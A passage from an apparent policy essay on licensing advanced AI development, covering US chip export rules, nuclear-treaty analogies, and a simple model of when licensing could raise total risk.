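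Data centers that already serve restricted companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a license, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, so the deadline falls in February 2027, and the rule's results are unknown. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. This may just move the rentals to a sixth country, although BIS can add destinations.

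Neither the rule nor the earlier controls are a proper test of Belfield's idea, because they restrict companies based on where they are located, not how they manage risk. A Chinese developer has no established way to earn chips by submitting to safety tests, so the controls give it little reason to join a licensing system. They also encourage it to buy chips from Chinese manufacturers, which would eventually remove the influence that Belfield's plan depends on.

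### States outside a treaty

A treaty could oblige other governments to license their own developers. For example, Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which each member would enforce limits on training within its territory. But a government can refuse to join, which leaves the same problem as a company that refuses to apply.

Nearly every country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel doesn't confirm it. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. The treaty failed to restrain some of the states that most wanted a bomb, but it may have restrained many others. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost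 of a weapons program must explain part of the difference.

India's case also suggests that a supplier may stop insisting on its conditions for access when it wants a country's friendship or business. India's nuclear test in 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters then tightened their rules, and India spent decades with little access to foreign nuclear technology. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the exporters exempted India, although it still hadn't joined the treaty. Judging by the 880,000 approved chips, the same could happen with AI.

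A country outside an AI treaty is more dangerous than one outside a nuclear treaty, because it could let a company publish a model that anyone can download, whereas India's weapons didn't give every other country a bomb. An AI treaty would need to include every country that can train such models, or control chips tightly enough to stop the others from training them. As of 2026, the countries that can train them include at least the United States and China. The two governments agreed in September to hold talks on AI, but they are still far from a treaty that limits training.

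### When licensing would raise total risk

Licensing increases total risk only if it adds more risk than it removes. Suppose it leads applicants to give up some dangerous work, non-applicants take on a share s of that work because of the rule, and the work is r times as dangerous when they do it. Total risk then rises if s × r is greater than 1. If non-applicants take on a fifth of the work, for example, it has to be more than five times as dangerous when they do it for total risk to rise. If the review also makes the remaining licensed work safer, r has to be higher still.

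Only additional work counts toward s. If a Chinese company would have trained the same model anyway, that is a reason to doubt that an American license is enough, but not to think the license does harm. For Make Sunsets, s is probably close to zero. For the rented chips it may be large, because Chinese companies moved much of their computing to other countries. But r would then be close to 1 unless the companies took more risks in Malaysia than they would have in China.

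Licensing could increase the danger by concentrating the market, even if nobody evaded the rule or moved abroad. If it left three developers instead of 20, a flaw in one model would affect far more people. The overall danger would rise only if the harm from such flaws outweighed the benefit of having fewer developers who could make a catastrophic mistake.

The formula also leaves out which developer is first to build a very powerful system. If being first brings a lasting advantage, a license could raise the risk without adding any work abroad. This would happen only if the review slowed the leaders enough for a less careful developer to overtake them. After the break-ins of 2026, nobody can assume that the American leaders are the more careful developers. The danger is greater under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act than under a licensing law with a short deadline for decisions, because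 the Act's pause has no fixed end and binds only developers within reach of American law.
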